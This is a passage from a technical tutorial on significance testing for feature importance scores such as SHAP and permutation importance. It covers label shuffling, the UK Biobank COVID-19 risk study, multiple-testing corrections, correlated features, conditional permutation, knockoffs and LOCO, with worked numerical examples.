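The feature with a tenth of the other's SHAP score has much stronger evidence behind it under either null distribution, so ranking the two features by p-value reverses their SHAP ranking. The smaller coefficient is 3 standard errors from 0 and the larger one is 1.5, because the smaller one was estimated from 400 times as many rows, which makes its standard error 20 times smaller.

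Importance and the p-value can also differ in a fixed linear model tested on held-out rows. If X1's coefficient were 0.01 instead of 1.0, its permutation importance would fall from 2.0 to 0.02, half of X2's. Each shuffle would also change the loss by 100 times less, so the same number of shuffles would beat the real column and the p-value would stay the same. The p-value here depends on how closely the feature tracks the part of the label that the other terms leave unexplained, not on how much the model uses the feature.

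The score measures how much a feature matters, and the p-value helps judge whether chance could have produced that score. Ranking features by p-value, as PIMP does, favours those whose effects are easy to detect, even if they are small.

### SHAP scores with p-values in the UK Biobank

Wong, Xiang and colleagues (2021) applied label shuffling to SHAP on a large scale in *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases*. Their data came from the UK Biobank, a long-term health study of about 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. They used boosted trees to predict severe or fatal COVID-19 from information collected years before the pandemic. One analysis covered 7,846 infected people, of whom 477 died, and others used 465,728 people with no known infection as the comparison group. The full model had 97 features, and a "lite" model had 27 that are easy to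 collect.

For each model, they computed every feature's mean absolute SHAP value, then shuffled the outcomes 500 times to obtain the scores under the null hypothesis. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/501, or about 0.002. The paper calls this p-value "permutation importance", although it does not measure a rise in loss.

Since deaths were rare, Wong and colleagues checked that the procedure did not produce too many false positives. They ran the whole procedure on 100 simulated data sets, each with 50,000 people and 10 features, only one of which was related to the outcome. Each data set had 976 people without the outcome for every person with it, or about 51 cases. For the nine unrelated features, the proportion of p-values below 0.05 stayed under 5%. The check supports the method for rare outcomes, but 10 simulated features are a much simpler case than 97 clinical measurements,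 many of which are correlated.

These are some of the results for deaths among infected people in the lite model:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.721 | 0.002 |
| Waist circumference | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Body mass index | 0.034 | 0.242 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Cognitive impairment | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Body mass index has nearly four times the SHAP score of type 1 diabetes, but about 120 of the 500 shuffled runs gave it a score at least as large as its real one, compared with about 9 for type 1 diabetes. In the full model of the same deaths, body mass index has a lower score, 0.015, but a p-value of 0.002. How often shuffling produces a score of a given size therefore depends on the model. One possible reason is that the full model spreads chance effects across 97 features, which lowers each feature's shuffled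 scores.

Some statistically significant scores were tiny. In the full model of severe illness among infected people, a past cancer diagnosis had a mean absolute SHAP value that rounds to 0.000 and a p-value of 0.026.

Wong and colleagues found that yes-or-no features tended to rank higher by p-value than by SHAP, while continuous features tended to rank higher by SHAP, and they were unsure why. Tree models' bias towards features with many distinct values would produce this pattern. A tree can split on body mass index at many values but on type 1 diabetes at only one, so body mass index gets higher scores by chance when the outcomes are shuffled.

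Averaging over everyone can also give a rare disease a low SHAP score even when it has a large effect on the few people who have it. For example, if a disease affects 1% of people and adds 0.5 to their log-odds of dying, their odds rise by 65%, but the mean absolute SHAP value is only about 0.01.

### Where permutation tests fail

#### Dependent rows

The formula is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled arrangement is as likely as the real one. This holds for independent rows but generally not for repeated measurements of the same patients.

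Suppose a study has 25 patients with 40 rows each, and both the feature and the label are fixed for each patient. The 1,000 rows then contain only 25 independent cases. For a useless feature, the correlation with the label typically differs from 0 by about 0.2. Shuffling the 1,000 rows freely gives a null distribution with a spread of only 0.03, so about three-quarters of useless features would have a p-value below 0.05.

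The remedy is to shuffle in a way that preserves the dependence. When each patient has one outcome, the analyst shuffles outcomes between patients and keeps each patient's rows together, as the Parkinson's study did. When the outcome changes from visit to visit, the analyst can shuffle within each patient. The "groups" setting in scikit-learn's function does this by exchanging labels only between rows of the same group. If a patient's label never changes, this has no effect on that patient's data.

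Time series have the same problem. If two unrelated series of daily values over a year each have a correlation of 0.9 between one day and the next, their correlation with each other typically differs from 0 by about 0.16. Shuffling the days produces correlations that typically differ from 0 by only 0.05, so about half of such pairs would look significant. Shuffling long blocks of consecutive days instead keeps most of the dependence between days, but the resulting p-values are approximate.

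#### Using the training rows twice

Testing a fixed model on its own training rows produces too many false positives, because the model has adapted to chance patterns in them. In the running example, X3's coefficient always has the sign that fits those rows, but on new rows the sign would be wrong half the time. The test therefore gives a p-value half as large as it should be, so about 10% of useless features pass the 5% threshold.

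Flexible models are more prone to misleading importance scores on training data. SLDS-LMU's slides describe a boosted-tree model trained on 50 rows with 20 features, with all the features and the label drawn as independent random numbers. Permutation importance on the training rows picks out the features the model overfitted, while on test rows it shows all 20 as irrelevant.

Refitting solves this problem because the model also overfits the shuffled labels, so the null distribution includes the effect of overfitting. This allowed Wong and colleagues to test SHAP scores from a method prone to overfitting. Refitting no longer gives this protection if the analyst selects features with the real labels and shuffles only afterwards.

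#### Many features tested at once

With 97 useless features and a threshold of 0.05, about five would appear significant by chance. Burk and colleagues describe two kinds of correction. One controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. The other controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant.

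Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k·0.05/m, finds the largest k that meets its limit, and declares the k smallest p-values significant. Five invented p-values show the difference:

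| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four features are significant without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, and two with Holm, which controls the family-wise error rate. Burk and colleagues consider controlling the false discovery rate often sufficient for exploration, but prefer controlling the family-wise error rate when a study has to confirm a claim. Benjamini-Hochberg can fail to control the false discovery rate under some forms of dependence between the tests. Benjamini-Yekutieli controls it under any dependence, but its thresholds are stricter, by a factor of about 5 for 97 features.

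The number of shuffles limits which features can pass a correction for multiple testing. With 97 features, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/97, or about 0.0005. The smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can give is 0.002, so no feature in the UK Biobank study could pass, not even age. At least 1,939 shuffles would be needed. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict, and four features with p-values of 0.002 would all pass. In the full model that compares deaths with the general population, 15 features reached 0.002.

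The mistaken formula b/B does the most harm when many tests are run. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none with any effect, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly 0, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, since 0 is below every limit. With the right formula, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, far above Holm's first limit of 0.05/30,000, so Holm's method declares no gene significant.

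To test only whether the best of many candidates is better than chance, a single test can replace a correction for multiple comparisons. *Excess Separability* uses the largest result over all layers as its statistic and recomputes that maximum for each shuffle, so the null distribution accounts for the selection of the best layer. The paper applies Benjamini-Hochberg only across different models and benchmarks.

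#### Reading a large p-value as "unused"

The p-value for x3 is 0.13 or 0.29, depending on the null distribution, but the fitted model still adds 0.3·x3 to every prediction. A large p-value means chance could easily have produced the result, not that the model ignores the feature.

In a sharper example from SLDS-LMU's slides, the label depends only on x3, while x1 and x2 are near-copies of each other and unrelated to the label. The fitted model is about 0.3·x1 − 0.3·x2 + x3, and x1 and x2 both have clearly positive permutation importance, like the near-copies in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues. With 1,000 label shuffles, the p-values for x1 and x2 are 0.83 and 0.82. Models trained on shuffled labels also give the near-copies large opposite coefficients, so the importance scores from the real labels are not unusual. The fitted model still responds strongly to x1 on any row where x1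 and x2 differ.

A large p-value doesn't prove that the feature is unrelated to the label. X2 has a real effect, but the test usually misses it with 25 rows. According to scikit-learn's documentation, a large p-value may mean that there is no real dependency or that the model was unable to use it.

The statistic can also miss some kinds of relation. Ewald and colleagues construct a label whose average depends only on X2 and whose spread depends on X1. Under squared error the best prediction is X2 alone, so X1 has a permutation importance of 0 however many rows there are, even though it helps predict how far the label is likely to be from that prediction. A loss that scores the whole predicted distribution could detect this relation.

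Determining whether a fixed model uses a feature does not require a significance test. If changing only that feature in some row changes the prediction, as it does for X3, the model uses it. Showing that a model does not use a feature is harder, because the model may respond to it only in some regions of the data, so a few unchanged predictions are not enough.

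## Testing when features are correlated

Shuffling a column also breaks its links with the other features. This does no harm in the running example, where the features are independent, but real datasets usually contain correlated features. The analyst then has to decide which association to test, and a small p-value from plain shuffling may reflect a different one.

### Marginal and conditional association

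A feature has a marginal association with the label if knowing that feature alone helps predict the label. It has a conditional association if it still helps once all the other features are known. Ewald and colleagues prove with two small examples that neither implies the other.

The first is the exclusive-or case from the previous section, where Y is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses, X1 and X2, is heads. X1 has no marginal association with Y, but it determines Y once X2 is known.

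In the second, Y equals X1, and X2 is X1 plus a little noise. If X1 has variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, X2 has a marginal correlation of 0.995 with Y, but it adds nothing once X1 is known. X1 also looks weak by the conditional standard, even though it determines Y, because X2 alone already accounts for 99% of the variance of Y and leaves only 1% for X1 to add.

The relevant association depends on the decision. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. To learn which ones are related to a disease, the doctor needs their marginal associations. To decide whether a costly biomarker is worth measuring in addition to the others, the doctor needs its association conditional on the others. To learn whether a particular group of biomarkers could replace it, the doctor needs to condition on that group only, which can give yet another answer.

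### How plain shuffling misleads

Suppose that X1 and Y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that X2 is an exact copy of X1, and that the model is f = x1 − x2. Every prediction on real data is 0, so the expected squared error is the variance of Y, which is 1. Shuffling X1 replaces it with X1′, a value from another row. The error becomes Y − X1′ + X2, a sum of three independent terms with variance 1 each, so the expected squared error rises to 3 and the permutation importance is 2.

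X1 scores as high here as it did in the original running example, where it drove the label. On 100 held-out rows, the shuffled losses are around 3 and the intact loss is around 1, so the permutation test from the previous section gives p = 0.001 with 999 shuffles. The test's null hypothesis is that X1 is independent of the label Y and the other features together. Rejecting it is correct because X1 equals X2, but the rejection is not evidence about Y.

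Marginal SHAP has the same problem. On each row, the SHAP values are x1 for the first feature and −x2 for the second. These cancel exactly, but their absolute values don't, so each feature gets a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.80 if X1 is standard normal. Conditional SHAP, which fills in absent features consistently with the known ones, gives both features 0.

Ordinary training can produce a model close to this one. The near-copies with coefficients of 0.36 and −0.36 came from a simulation in which Ewald and colleagues drew 10,000 rows and trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on 70% of them. X1, X3 and X5 were independent normal features, X2 was X1 plus tiny noise, and X4 was X3 plus somewhat larger noise. The label was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise. The model reached an R² of 0.997 on the test rows despite its unnecessary terms for X1 and X2.

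This happened even with 7,000 training rows. The two columns differ by only about 0.001 on a typical row, so the data barely constrain how the weight is divided between them, and the standard error of either coefficient is about 1.2. On real rows the two terms together change a prediction by about 0.0004, but shuffling one of the columns raises the loss by 2 · 0.36² = 0.26, about 25 times the model's test loss of 0.010.

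#### The running example with a correlation

A less extreme correlation also causes problems. If the rule is Y = 1.0·X1 + 0.2·X2 + noise, as before, but the useless X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, then X3 has a marginal association with the label, entirely through X1, and still has no conditional association.

With 25 rows, the standard errors of the coefficients of X1 and X3 rise from 0.2 to about 0.46, and the two errors tend to have opposite signs. An unremarkable fit is

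f(x) = 0.7·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·x3.

The model gives X1 too little weight, and X3 partly compensates for this. Shuffling X3 removes that compensation, so X3's permutation importance on new rows is now 0.16 instead of 0. The permutation test would give X3 a p-value below 0.05 in about four out of five sets of 100 held-out rows.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) derives the general formula for linear models. When a useless feature is correlated with one other feature, its expected score is twice the product of its coefficient, their correlation, and the error in the other feature's coefficient. Here that is 2 · 0.3 · 0.9 · 0.3 ≈ 0.16. Adding held-out rows does not reduce the expected score, because the trained model's coefficients stay the same, but it makes the false finding look more certain.

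### Extrapolation

Flexible models add a second problem. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue that shuffling forces a model to predict for rows unlike any it was trained on. Their paper, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, is an extended version of the one by Hooker and Mentch. If a table records each person's sex and whether they are pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men. The model still returns a prediction, which depends on how the learning method behaves where it has no data.

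They tested this on ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a label that was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network on 2,000 rows, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the same order for all three models. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for the linear model, but for the forest and the network those two ranked above the other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

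More data reduced this error, but removed it only when the correlation was weak. In a second run, the two correlated features had a coefficient of 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, counting up from the least important. With strong correlation, their average rank fell as the number of rows grew, but never below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

A smaller experiment showed the mechanism. The label was x1 plus noise, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so the 200 training points lay close to a diagonal line. A tree divides the square into rectangles, and a rectangle that covers an empty corner must also contain some training points. In the corner where x1 is low and x2 is high, some trees use a rectangle that extends from the low end of the diagonal and predict a low label, while others use one that extends from the high end and predict a high label. The forest averages these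 predictions, so its output in the corner depends on x2 even though the label does not. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into such corners, which makes x2 look important. With neural networks, predictions away from the diagonal instead varied greatly from one trained network to the next, and this extra variation raised the loss after shuffling.

Hooker and colleagues attribute the bias to the combination of correlated features and a flexible model, since neither alone caused a large bias in their experiments. The linear model did well because 2,000 rows with little noise were enough to estimate its coefficients accurately. With 25 noisy rows, as in the running example, a linear model also assigns importance to the wrong feature because of errors in its coefficients.

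### Four ways to test conditional association

The remedies either compare the real feature with a version that carries no information beyond the other features, or remove the feature and retrain. All need at least one extra model.

#### Shuffling or sampling conditionally

Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the row's other features. If the feature is independent of the label given the other features, the replacement has the same joint distribution with the label and the other features as the original, so the expected loss stays the same for any model. Conditional importance therefore can't produce the false signals of plain shuffling, provided that the replacements come from the correct conditional distribution.

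Chamma and colleagues implement the test as follows:

1. Train the main model and set aside held-out rows.
2. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature from the other features.
3. Split each held-out value of the feature into the second model's prediction and the residual, which is the part left over.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
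5. Run the main model on the new column, record each row's rise in loss, and repeat with fresh shuffles.
6. Divide the average rise by its estimated standard deviation, and read a p-value from the normal distribution.

In the correlated version of the running example, the best prediction of X3 from X1 is 0.9·x1. For a row with x1 = 1.5 and x3 = 1.2, the prediction is 1.35 and the residual is −0.15. Swapping in a residual of 0.40 from another row changes x3 to 1.75, which is still plausible for x1 = 1.5. Plain shuffling could have changed x3 to an implausible value such as −2.

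The null hypothesis is that the feature is independent of the label given the other features. The analyst must estimate the feature's distribution given the others, and the method can fail if this estimate is poor. Shuffling residuals assumes that they do not depend on the other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls this assumption restrictive in general, though it holds for independent features and for multivariate normal ones. For instance, incomes vary more at 50 than at 20, so adding a 50-year-old's residual to a 20-year-old's predicted income can produce an implausible person.

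Burk and colleagues offer several ways to draw the replacements. Assuming a multivariate normal distribution is fast but only suits continuous features. Conditional inference trees and adversarial random forests also handle categories, though adversarial random forests take more computation. An older method for random forests, by Strobl and colleagues, shuffles the feature only among rows in the same bin of the other features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that with many other features the bins must be large to contain enough rows, and shuffling within a large bin may still require much extrapolation.

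A poor sampler does less harm when the main model is good. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes this as double robustness, meaning that either a good sampler or a good model is enough to recognise a useless feature. The running example shows why. If the sampler predicts X3 as c·x1 instead of 0.9·x1, but gets its variance right, the expected score of X3 is

2 · 0.3 · 0.3 · (0.9 − c),

where the first 0.3 is X3's coefficient and the second is the error in X1's. The sampler's error multiplies the model's error, so if either is zero, so is the score. A sampler with c = 0.8 gives 0.018. Plain shuffling corresponds to c = 0 and gives 0.16.

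Even with a good sampler, the p-value can be unreliable. For a useless feature, the score and its variance both shrink towards zero as the models improve, so the normal approximation can break down. According to *Semi-knockoffs*, researchers either add a small term to the variance or use a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and requires separate test rows.

#### The conditional randomization test

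This test, due to Candès and colleagues, works like a permutation test but uses conditional draws instead of shuffling. The analyst draws B new versions of the column from its distribution given the other features, refits the model on each, recomputes the statistic, and uses the same p-value formula as before. The test has the same null hypothesis as conditional permutation and works with any statistic, including mean absolute SHAP.

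In the correlated running example, refitting with conditional draws gives coefficients for X3 with a standard deviation of 0.46. The observed coefficient of 0.3 is well within that spread, so the p-value is about 0.51. Shuffling the column freely and refitting gives a standard deviation of only 0.2, because the shuffled column is no longer correlated with X1. The p-value is then 0.13, and with this test about 39% of training samples would produce p ≤ 0.05 for X3, although it adds no information beyond X1. The mean absolute SHAP of X3 has nearly the same p-values as its coefficient because the two are almost proportional.

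If the conditional distribution is known exactly, the p-value is valid for any sample size and any model, even a poor one. In practice the analyst has to estimate the distribution, and errors in the estimate can produce false positives. The test is also slow because it needs B refits for every feature. Chamma and colleagues tested a faster version that first "distils" the other features' information, but it used a sparse linear or logistic model and did well only where the data contained no interactions.

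#### Knockoffs and conditional predictive impact

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated jointly and without using the label. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. An analyst can therefore fit one model to the features and copies together and compare each feature's importance score with its copy's. A feature that has no association with the label given the other features is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of features that score well below their copies estimates how many score well above them by chance.

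If 20 original features score higher than their copies by more than some margin and one scores lower by more than that margin, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. The method controls this rate across all the selected features but gives no p-values for individual features. It also needs many real effects. Even if no feature scores lower than its copy by more than the margin, reaching a rate of 10% takes at least 10 that score higher by more than the margin, so the method could never select anything at that rate in a table with three features.

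Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact gives a result for each feature. It replaces one column of the held-out rows with its knockoff, runs the model without refitting it, and tests whether the average rise in loss per row is above zero. This takes little compute once the knockoffs exist, but generating them requires the joint distribution of all the features. Chamma and colleagues warn that even a fairly small error in that distribution can lead to large errors in the test. Burk and colleagues note that few knockoff programs handle a mixture of continuous and categorical features, and their package offers a version based on adversarial random forests for such data.

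#### Leaving the feature out

LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) retrains the model without the feature and measures the rise in loss on held-out rows. The retrained model uses only realistic rows, and the analyst need not model the features. Under squared error, the null hypothesis is that the best prediction is equally good without the feature. This is weaker than conditional independence, because a feature may affect the spread of the label without affecting its average.

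To get a p-value, the analyst can compare the two models' losses on each held-out row and test whether the differences tend to be positive. The result applies to that pair of trained models, and training also varies randomly, so Burk and colleagues recommend several refits when the learner is stochastic. With hundreds of features and a slow learner, even one refit per feature takes a lot of compute.

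These are the expected scores for the correlated running example, assuming the correlations in the 25 training rows match those in the population:

| Feature | Fitted β | True b | Permutation importance | Conditional permutation importance | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| X2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| X3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.02 |

Plain shuffling ranks X3 above X2, and the two conditional scores correct the order. They also cut X1's score to a fraction of its plain value, because most of the information X1 carries about the label is also in X3. The variance of X1 that X3 cannot predict is only 0.19, so for a perfect linear model with coefficient b on X1, the LOCO score would be 0.19b². The conditional permutation score would be twice that, for the same reason that plain shuffling doubles the score. Hooker and colleagues prove that,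 under squared error, their conditional and retraining measures all estimate this quantity, apart from the factor of 2.

If two features are almost identical, each adds little once the other is known, so both have conditional importance close to 0, however strongly they predict the label. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to the definition of conditional importance and advise removing near-duplicates beforehand or testing features in groups. In the running example, dropping X1 and X3 together raises the loss by about 0.98.

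### Error rates in simulations

Chamma and colleagues compared plain and conditional shuffling of the inputs to a deep neural network. Their first simulation had 300 rows and 100 features in ten blocks, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block. Only five features, each from a different block, affected the label. They ran each setting 100 times and counted how often a useless feature had a p-value below 0.05.

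As the correlation rose, plain shuffling exceeded the 5% limit, while conditional shuffling stayed at it. Both methods ranked the useful features above the useless ones almost equally well. A ranking from plain shuffling can therefore be usable even when its p-values are wrong.

The result held for 50 features with a correlation of 0.8, in samples of 100 to 1,000 rows and for five kinds of relation between features and label. A wider comparison at 1,000 rows covered nine methods:

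| Method | False positives near 5% | Power to detect real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional shuffling, neural network | Yes | Strong |
| Conditional shuffling, random forest | Yes | Poor |
| Knockoff-based conditional predictive impact | Yes | Poor |
| LOCO | Yes | Poor |
| Distilled conditional randomization test | Yes | Good only without interactions |
| Plain shuffling, neural network | No | Strong |
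| Strobl and colleagues' conditional forest method | No | Strong |
| Testing each feature alone with a linear model | No | Good only without interactions |
| "Lazy" approximation to LOCO | No | Poor |

Because LOCO and the knockoff test have low power, a large p-value from either is weak evidence that a feature is useless. The neural network had an advantage in these simulations because it could learn the interactions that some of them included. Testing each feature alone counts as failing here only because it tests for marginal association, while the comparison uses conditional association as the ground truth.

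The same team tried both kinds of shuffling on data from 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, using brain scans and social variables to predict outcomes such as age, mood and smoking. For age, 66 brain measurements came out as important under plain shuffling, but 16 of them did not under conditional shuffling. This fits the simulations, but nobody knows which of the 16 are really useless.

Retraining the model does not guarantee the right false positive rate. Hooker and colleagues report a simulation with ten informative or partly informative features and a varying number of noise features, each with a correlation of 0.7 with one of the ten. The noise features added no information about the label once the ten were known. The test compared a forest trained with the real noise features to one trained with substitutes. When the substitutes were shuffled columns, the noise features were significant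 far more than 5% of the time in many settings, and more often as their number grew. The rate was close to 5% when the substitutes were drawn from the true conditional distribution or were knockoffs.

This happens because correlated noise can improve a forest's predictions when the signal is weak, even though it contains no new information. Hooker and colleagues warn that tests that drop the features, including LOCO, can fail in the same way. They regard conditional sampling followed by retraining as essentially the gold standard.

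### Keeping the replacement values realistic

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, looked for replacements that stay closer to the data. They first note that shuffling residuals can still create impossible values. For example, when two features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fall outside that range.

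The first proposal converts each feature to normal scores, the values that the same ranks would have in a normal distribution. It then shuffles the residuals on that scale and converts the results back. An extremely low score becomes the lowest value in the data, so no result can fall outside the observed range. The second proposal makes knockoffs on the normal scale. Both methods provably reproduce the original distribution if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal.

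The third proposal divides a feature's range into narrow intervals instead of shuffling its values. For each row, it compares the model's predictions at the two ends of the interval that contains the row's value. The feature changes only slightly, so the model extrapolates little.

All three proposals were tested on Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature example. The true importance of each of the two correlated features drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Plain shuffling did not show this drop for any of the three models, and for the random forest the scores of the two features rose. The first two proposals came close to the true values for the linear model and the neural network, but their scores varied more for the random forest. The interval method did not work as a substitute. One of its two scores was far from the true values and ranked the features wrongly,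 and the other treated the correlated features as if they were independent. The test also favoured the first two proposals, because the simulated features were generated from a Gaussian copula.

On the Boston Housing data, with 506 records and 13 features, they fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions that reached an R² of 0.92 on test rows. These are two of its scores, with ZN being the share of land zoned for large plots and CRIM the crime rate:

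| Feature | Plain shuffling | Shuffled residuals on the normal scale | Knockoffs on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZN | 220 | 0.72 | 54 |
| CRIM | 95 | 0.65 | Not stated |

The variance of house values is only 84, so a score of 220 must come from unrealistic predictions. The two corrected scores for ZN differ by a factor of 75, although they should agree if the features follow a Gaussian copula. The direction of the correction is therefore clear, but the size of ZN's conditional importance remains uncertain.

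The same regression also produced strange SHAP values. House 63 had a market value of 8.8 thousand dollars and a predicted value of 6.0, but the SHAP value for its property tax was 448. One of the predictions used to compute it was about −1,000. The random forest's importance scores hardly changed when Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling. A forest averages training labels, so its predictions stay within the range of those labels, whereas products of features in a regression can grow without limit.

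### Which association each score can reveal

According to Ewald and colleagues, the conditions under which a non-zero score indicates an association in the population depend on which score is used. An "optimal" model here is the best possible one under the loss in use.

| A non-zero value of | Shows | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal association | The feature is independent of the other features given the label |
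| Loss reduction from a model with only this feature | Marginal association | The model is optimal |
| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional association | The replacement values come from the right distribution |
| LOCO | Conditional association | Both models are optimal |
| SAGE with the conditional value function | Association given at least one set of the other features, possibly the empty set | The model is optimal |

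The conditions concern expected values, so an estimate above zero still needs a test. Mean absolute SHAP is not in the table because it does not use the label. Conditional permutation importance makes the weakest assumptions about the model. With a bad model it can miss a real association, but its expected value cannot be positive if the feature and the label are independent given the other features.

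A score of zero is harder to interpret. Under squared error, a feature that changes only the spread of the label can score zero. Cross-entropy, a loss that scores predicted probabilities, avoids this problem if the model is optimal. For permutation importance, the features must also be independent, both overall and given the label. To test for marginal association, Ewald and colleagues suggest that a direct test of the feature against the label may be more suitable than any importance score. Shuffling the labels and recomputing a simple correlation would be enough, and it requires no model.

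In their 10,000-row simulation, permutation importance missed X3, which predicts the label only through X4, probably because both models relied on X4 instead. LOCO and conditional permutation importance identified only X5. X4 is also conditionally associated with the label, since the label was computed from X4 and not from its near-copy X3. But its expected conditional score is about 0.04, too small to notice on a chart beside X5's 4.0.

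In conditional SAGE and conditional SHAP, "conditional" describes how the method fills in absent features. It does not mean that the score measures conditional association. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of a label that depends only on X0, where X1 has a correlation of 0.6 with X0. X1 alone can account for 0.6² = 36% of the variance that X0 explains, but it adds nothing once X0 is known. Shapley's formula averages these two contributions and gives X1 18% of the credit. In a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), a feature that the model never used had a conditional importance of 1.28 and a marginal importance of exactly 0.

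Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that any importance measure should be zero exactly when the feature has no association with the label given the other features. Shapley-based scores do not meet this requirement, and the researchers warn that selecting features with them can lead to false discoveries.

### When plain shuffling is the right measure

Plain shuffling is still useful for showing how a fixed model depends on its inputs. Suppose the two columns in f = x1 − x2 come from two sensors that measure the same thing. If the first sensor breaks and sends random readings, the loss rises from 1 to 3. Permutation importance predicts this increase correctly, while conditional permutation importance is 0 and misses it. Whoever runs the model needs to know that it depends on both sensors, even though neither is related to the label.

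Hooker and colleagues accept this distinction. They separate their own question, which is about the relation that a learning method is trying to estimate, from a "model audit", which summarises how a given trained model behaves. For a linear model, plain shuffling also matches the usual reading of a coefficient as the effect of changing one feature while holding the rest fixed, even when features are correlated.

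Not everyone wants correlated features to lose credit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area are correlated. An analyst looking for unique information will want to discount both features, but one who only wants useful predictors may not, because either feature predicts the price well.

Even in an audit, the size of a plain score may depend mostly on rows that will never occur. The regression's score of 220 for ZN correctly measures the effect of shuffling that column, but it reveals little about how the regression values actual houses. Borgonovo and colleagues check for this by plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In their plot for ZN, the shuffled predictions had a long tail that disappeared under restricted shuffling. *TRIP* (2025) formally tests whether extrapolation has inflated a permutation score.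 In its simulations, the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5, and the test flagged the strongly dependent features whose plain scores far exceeded their conditional ones.

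## Confidence intervals and tests for SHAP and other importance scores

Charts of mean absolute SHAP values usually have no error bars. For a fixed model, the standard error of each mean is the standard deviation of the absolute SHAP values across the held-out rows, divided by the square root of the number of rows. In the running example with independent features, X3's SHAP value is 0.3·x3. Over 1,000 held-out rows, its absolute value averages about 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The standard error is 0.006, and the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.25.

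That interval is wrong as a statement about the population. The best possible prediction function, 1.0·x1 + 0.2·x2, doesn't use X3, so X3's true score is 0. More held-out data would not bring the interval down to 0, because the average and its standard error are both proportional to the fitted coefficient. For a normally distributed feature in a linear model, the ratio of the average to its standard error is 1.32 times the square root of the number of rows, whatever the coefficient. With 100 rows, the average for every such feature the model uses is about 13 standard errors above zero, even if the feature is pure noise.

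### The upward bias of mean absolute SHAP

The score is also too high on average. Over many training samples, X3's fitted coefficient is negative as often as it is positive, so its errors cancel, but the score averages absolute values, which cannot cancel. With 25 training rows, the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its average absolute value is 0.2 · 0.80 = 0.16. Multiplying this by 0.80, the average absolute value of x3, gives an expected mean absolute SHAP of 0.13.

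| Feature | True coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP of the best function | Expected score after training on 25 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| X2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The bias is negligible for strong features and largest for useless ones, so it narrows the gap between X2 and X3. Retraining the model on 100 fresh samples and averaging the scores would not reduce it, because that average settles at 0.13. More training data reduces the bias, to 0.013 with 2,500 rows, but standard errors shrink at the same rate, so the bias stays just as large relative to them.

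### Intervals for the population score

Whitehouse and colleagues developed confidence intervals for the population version of the score. This version uses the SHAP values of the best possible prediction function, μ₀(x) = E[Y | X = x], rather than those of a trained model, and calculates them with the marginal value function. If φ(x) is the resulting SHAP value of one feature at the point x, the target is the population average of |φ(X)|ᵖ. Setting p = 1 gives the mean absolute SHAP, and p = 2 gives the mean squared SHAP.

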